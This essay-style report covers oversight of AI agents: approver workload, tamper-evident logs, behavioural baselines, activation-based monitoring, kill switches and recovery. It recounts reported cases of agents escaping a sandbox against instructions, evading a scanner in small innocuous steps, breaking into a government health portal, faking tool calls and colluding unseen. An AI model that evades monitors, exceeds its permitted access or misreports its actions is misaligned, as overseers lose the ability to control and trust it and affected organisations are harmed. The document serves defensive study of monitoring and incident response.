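If an approver sees that a supplier's account number doesn't match the one on record, has ten minutes to decide and the authority to refuse, and approves the payment anyway, much of the responsibility is hers. But suppose it was her 180th request of the day, and the screen showed only the agent's statement that it had verified the account. A careful person would probably have approved it too. The responsibility then lies mainly with whoever decided how many requests she would get and what she would see.

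An approver should answer for the checks she could reasonably have made, because approvers may stop reading requests if the company doesn't hold them responsible. But the people who design the approval process respond to incentives too. If the company always blames the approver, the designers can keep sending her more requests without being held responsible for the errors she misses.

A company can test what its approvers can detect by mixing requests with known faults into the real ones, as long as approving a test request has no effect. If attentive, qualified staff catch only one in seven, misses are normal for the process, and managers who keep that process have accepted them. If staff catch nearly all of the faults, a miss more likely reflects a lapse by the approver. The company needs a fair number of tests before drawing that conclusion, since even 20 catches out of 20 are compatible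 with a miss rate of up to about 14%.

The tests might also improve approvers' performance. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, and they rated it as high on 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect. If an approver misses a fault, her sincere statement that she checked carefully is therefore weak evidence that the fault was impossible to find. Her signature is also weak evidence that she was able to find it.

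Before deploying the agent, the company should write down which faults the approver is expected to catch and who is responsible for the others. For an email to the consultant, the director could be responsible for checking the recipient and the purpose, and the data team for making sure the system labels bank details correctly. The agent's owner would be responsible for the 190 requests a day that go ahead without the director's approval.

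## Detecting a rogue agent, stopping it and recovering

If 190 of the reporting agent's requests go ahead each day without the director's approval, some harmful ones will eventually get past the automatic checks too. The company then has to notice the harm, stop the agent and repair what it can. Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* quotes OWASP's seven groups of mitigations for rogue agents and applies them to his health-data agent. Apart from isolation, which is mainly part of the agent's design, they range from keeping logs to deciding when an agent may run again.

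### Logs that reveal tampering

OWASP recommends immutable, signed logs of every action, tool call and message between agents. A common way to reveal tampering is to store with each entry a short digest computed from that entry and the previous digest. If someone edits an old entry, its digest no longer matches. A separate service should sign the digests, because an agent that held the signing key could forge them.

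A signature proves that a log entry hasn't changed since somebody wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Agents in the Hugging Face incident faked some of their tool calls, so the harness and the systems that receive requests should write the logs, rather than the agents. Velida keeps records of the conversation, each request's route through his system, and what the database did. If the database recorded a query for bank details that doesn't appear in the agent's conversation, an investigator can start by examining that query.

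His conversation records list the tools the agent called, but not what it passed to them. Someone reading them could notice a health agent looking up meals to answer a question about sleep. Similar records for the reporting agent wouldn't show whether it had emailed the finance director or a stranger. Fuller logs will contain customers' data, so the company also has to restrict who can read them.

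### A baseline for an agent that varies

A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour so that a monitor can compare new runs with it. Velida's agent normally makes one to three tool calls per message, so he suggests an alert when it makes more than five. This would catch a fault he imagines, in which a model update makes the agent call all 12 of its tools even when the user only says hello. But a request to compare several months of sleep, meals, exercise and weight might also set it off.

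The reporting agent's normal behavior is harder to describe. It might finish one report in 20 steps and need 60 for the next because the usual source of exchange rates was down and a regional total looked odd. Limits loose enough to allow the longer run would also allow a harmful email, which is a single ordinary tool call. Tighter limits would raise alarms about good work.

Measuring more features of each run can increase false alarms. Suppose a monitor tracks 20 features, and a harmless run has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit on each. If the features are independent, about 18% of harmless runs (1 − 0.99^20) will exceed at least one limit.

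An operator can also write the baseline instead of learning it from past runs. OWASP calls this a signed behavioural manifest, which declares the agent's expected tools, capabilities and goals so that another service can check each action against it. Velida's example lists the 12 tools, one permitted web domain and a maximum of six tool calls per message. Checking against these limits doesn't flag an unusual route that stays within them, but it also misses a permitted email with the wrong file attached.

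For an agent whose paths vary a lot, a baseline of its effects seems better: whom it contacts, which tables it reads and how much money it moves. Whether the reporting agent takes 20 steps or 60, it should rarely write to a new outside address. The operator still has to revise the baseline when the job or the model changes. Velida fixes the model version in his configuration so that it can't change unnoticed.

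### What a monitor can read

Monitors differ in the evidence available to them.

| Evidence | What it could reveal about the reporting agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | An email to a new outside address | Misses steps that are harmful only in combination |
| Sequences of actions | A query for bank details, then an upload to a sharing site | The harm may become clear only near the end |
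| Written reasoning | A stated plan to get round a block | The model may omit its plan or describe it wrongly |
| Internal activations | Effects of a planted instruction that don't appear in its text | Requires access to the model's internals and a suitable baseline |

Fixed rules can monitor the first two kinds of evidence with little computation, as they do when they check an action in advance. OWASP also recommends watchdog agents, which check other agents' behaviour and look for signs of collusion. Like a second model that judges actions, a watchdog may share the blind spots of the agents it watches, so it should work from the harness's logs. It should also have no other task, since none of the agents working together in the Hugging Face incident alerted a person.

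### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the public project's request that contributors submit results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted the results publicly.

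In another run, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model got around the scanner in a series of steps that could each look acceptable. It stated its purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so a monitor that read either could have caught it. But written reasoning is a less dependable signal in the newest models, so an operator shouldn't rely on it alone.

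OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out, which looks more like good luck than low severity.

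OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI changed the model as well as the monitoring and gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how much the monitor contributed. A monitor also protects only the runs it is connected to. One day before OpenAI published this account on 20 July, it detected the agents that had attacked Hugging Face during a different evaluation.

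### Detection from internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Xu, Tan and colleagues used activations to find compromised agents whose writing looked normal. They presented their system, AcMAS, in *When Agents Go Rogue* at a machine-learning conference in July 2026.

AcMAS takes the activations from the model's final layer at the last token of each response, which form a long list of numbers, h. To build a baseline, it scales the lists from harmless runs to the same length and averages them, giving a normal profile μ. It then scores each new response:

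δ = 1 − ⟨h / ‖h‖, μ⟩

The term in angle brackets measures how closely the direction of the new activations matches that of the normal profile. δ grows as the two directions diverge, and AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds 0.12. Xu and colleagues set this threshold using examples of known attacks. The check adds about three milliseconds to each response.

They tested AcMAS on teams of agents facing misleading prompts, manipulated tool results and false memory entries. Some teams worked in fixed rounds, while in others each agent acted whenever it had a task ready. The main score, F1, combines the share of alarms that were real with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. AcMAS scored between 0.93 and 0.95 with fixed rounds and between 0.92 and 0.94 without them. The best rival, which analyses the pattern of messages between agents, averaged about 0.71 and 0.43. (The paper's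 summary compares AcMAS with a score of 0.38 in the second case, but no rival's average in the results table is that figure.)

These results are strong, but they depend on having the right baseline. When Xu and colleagues applied a baseline from general-knowledge questions to agents using tools, AcMAS flagged every harmless case. Adding 100 harmless examples of the new task to the 100 old ones made no difference. With 300 new examples, the false-alarm rate fell to 7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that recalculating the baseline from scratch would take only 50 to 100 examples, which seems manageable for an agent whose tasks rarely change but less so for one that gets a new kind of task every week.

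Automatically updating the baseline creates another risk, because an attacker who changed an agent's behaviour slowly enough might shift the baseline along with it. In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS makes each new profile from 70% of the old one and 30% of the latest activations it considers normal. This improves detection, since F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87 without it. But after ten rounds, the original profile makes up only about 3% of the current one (0.7^10). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested such gradual attacks.

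The method also requires an open model, because companies that rent a model through an online service usually can't see its activations. Every attack in the study planted false or hostile material. An agent that deletes a database to finish its job may have ordinary activations, so these scores don't show whether the method would detect overreach.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take 20,000 actions a day, five of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 4.5 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so about 4% of its roughly 104 alarms are real.

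Checking the alarms at five minutes each would take one person nearly nine hours a day. She would see about 22 false alarms for every real one, which is likely to wear down her attention as constant approval requests do. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 4,400.

AcMAS wrongly flagged between 4% and 7% of harmless cases in its main tests, but most of its alarms were real because the researchers had compromised up to 40% of the agents. If it checked 20,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, even a 4% false-alarm rate would produce about 800 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of all alarms would be real. A buyer should therefore ask how common attacks were in a supplier's test before relying on the reported precision.

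A second check can reduce the reviewer's load. If it passes on 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the reviewer gets about nine alarms a day, four of them real. But the two checks together miss about one harmful action a day, compared with one every two days with the first check alone. These figures assume that the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, so the second check needs to use different evidence, such as the database's own log.

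The response to an alarm should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing work on a report that isn't due until Friday does little harm, so the monitor can do that automatically. Pausing 100 customer conversations a day would be much more disruptive, so a company might automatically pause only payments and deletions in them. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

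### The Medicare portal

The people affected by a rogue agent can remain unaware for months if nobody connects a monitor or passes on an alarm. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in eastern Australia).

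OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It found the intrusion 54 days after it happened, while searching the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs following the Hugging Face incident. Nobody had been alerted while the intrusion was happening. The government had missed it too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

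OpenAI took another 30 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. On 10 September, the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Several senior bodies, including the prime minister's office, did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

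The first notice also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. But News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the agent had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. An organisation that receives such a notice should change any passwords that may have been exposed, without waiting for a complete account.

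In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. An OpenAI executive later told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors tests in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 84 days, although it is one case described by the company itself.

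In November, Australia's government said it would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Until then, companies could choose whether to notify, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Operators can write down whom they will contact about an incident, how soon and through which channel before any law requires it.

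### Shutdown and revoked credentials

OWASP recommends kill switches and credential revocation that can disable an agent immediately. A kill switch stops the harness from running the agent, while revocation makes other systems reject the agent's requests. The operator needs both, because a script the agent started may keep running after the agent stops, using credentials the script already has.

Velida can disable his agent's identity without changing the application around it, so the rest of the service keeps working. He expects the agent's next tool call to fail. The call will fail if the receiving system checks whether the identity is still active, but a system that checks only a credential's signature and expiry date may accept the credential until it expires, and Velida's last about an hour. An operator should test this by disabling the identity during a harmless run and measuring how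 long each system continues to accept the agent's requests.

Disabling a rogue agent isn't enough if it has copied itself. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* describes a scenario in which an agent does this using a company's own provisioning system. The operator should be able to list every running instance and revoke each one's access. PointGuard AI, which sells such controls, advertises kill switches that work in milliseconds. That speed is useful once somebody has noticed a problem, but it would have made little difference to an intrusion that went unnoticed for 54 days.

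### Quarantine

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Responders should save the agent's context, memory, files, configuration and logs before anyone cleans up. Velida's recovery plan includes deleting misleading conversations so they can't influence later ones, which is sensible once investigators have copied them.

OWASP recommends moving a suspicious agent to a sandbox and examining it there. Investigators can rerun it with simulated tools and change one thing at a time, such as the model version or a memory entry. A clean rerun doesn't prove the original fault is gone, because the agent may have detected the simulation and behaved differently.

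Removing one agent can also stop a whole team from working. Xu and colleagues tested this with five specialist agents that answered questions requiring several facts. When a defence removed the agents it suspected, the team produced a final answer in 68% of cases, down from 96%. AcMAS instead adjusts a suspected agent's activations and has it write the response again:

h′ = h + λ(μ − h)

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the agent's distance from the normal profile. With this correction, the team still produced an answer in 96% of cases, and attacks succeeded in 5% instead of 15%. Its answers were almost as accurate as without an attack.

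Correction could be useful when a team has to keep working, but it doesn't remove a false entry from an agent's memory or withdraw the agent's credentials. It is safer to stop an agent that handles payments and have a person or a fixed program take over, even if the work takes longer.

### What shutdown does not undo

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If the reporting agent has emailed customers' bank details to a consultant, the company can ask him to delete them, but it can't be sure that no copy survives. It may also have to tell the customers. If the agent read a password, that password still works after the agent is disabled, so somebody has to change it in every system that accepts it.

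OpenAI quickly closed the public post that its long-running model had made on GitHub, but other participants in the competition had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by another company's AI agent. The post did little harm because it contained a useful training method, but if it had contained customer records, they would have been just as hard to take back.

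Delegated tasks may also continue after the agent that assigned them is stopped. Suppose the coordinating agent asks the email agent to send a file at six o'clock, and the operator disables the coordinator at five. The email agent will still send the file because it has its own credentials. To prevent this, the harness should label every task with the run that started it, so that the operator can cancel all of that run's tasks together. Investigators can also use the labels to find notes, scheduled jobs and altered records that the run left behind. If they miss a false note, the next agent may read it and repeat the mistake.

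### Conditions for return to service

OWASP sets four conditions for returning an agent to service: a trusted baseline, fresh evidence that the agent behaves as expected, checks on the components it depends on, and human approval. Restoring the old instructions won't fix a fault caused by a changed model, for example, so the company has to verify the model version, tools, permissions and memory before turning the agent back on.

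Challenge tasks can provide the evidence, and OWASP also recommends repeating them while an agent is in service. Velida suggests asking his agent what medication to take and checking that it refers the user to a health professional without calling any tools. A few such questions can catch an obvious fault but are unlikely to reveal a rare one.

If the reporting agent emailed the wrong person in 2% of runs, then by the rule of three it takes about 150 test runs without that error to be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen. Those runs should recreate the conditions of the original failure. OpenAI tried to do this with its replays, but it warns that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same thing again.

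Velida recommends restoring access gradually. The reporting agent could first regain read-only access to the totals and save drafts for the director. It could regain the email tool after a period of clean runs. The person who approves each stage should know what caused the fault and what changed, and should have the authority to keep the agent switched off. If investigators can't find the cause, the company can still return the agent to work without the tool it misused.
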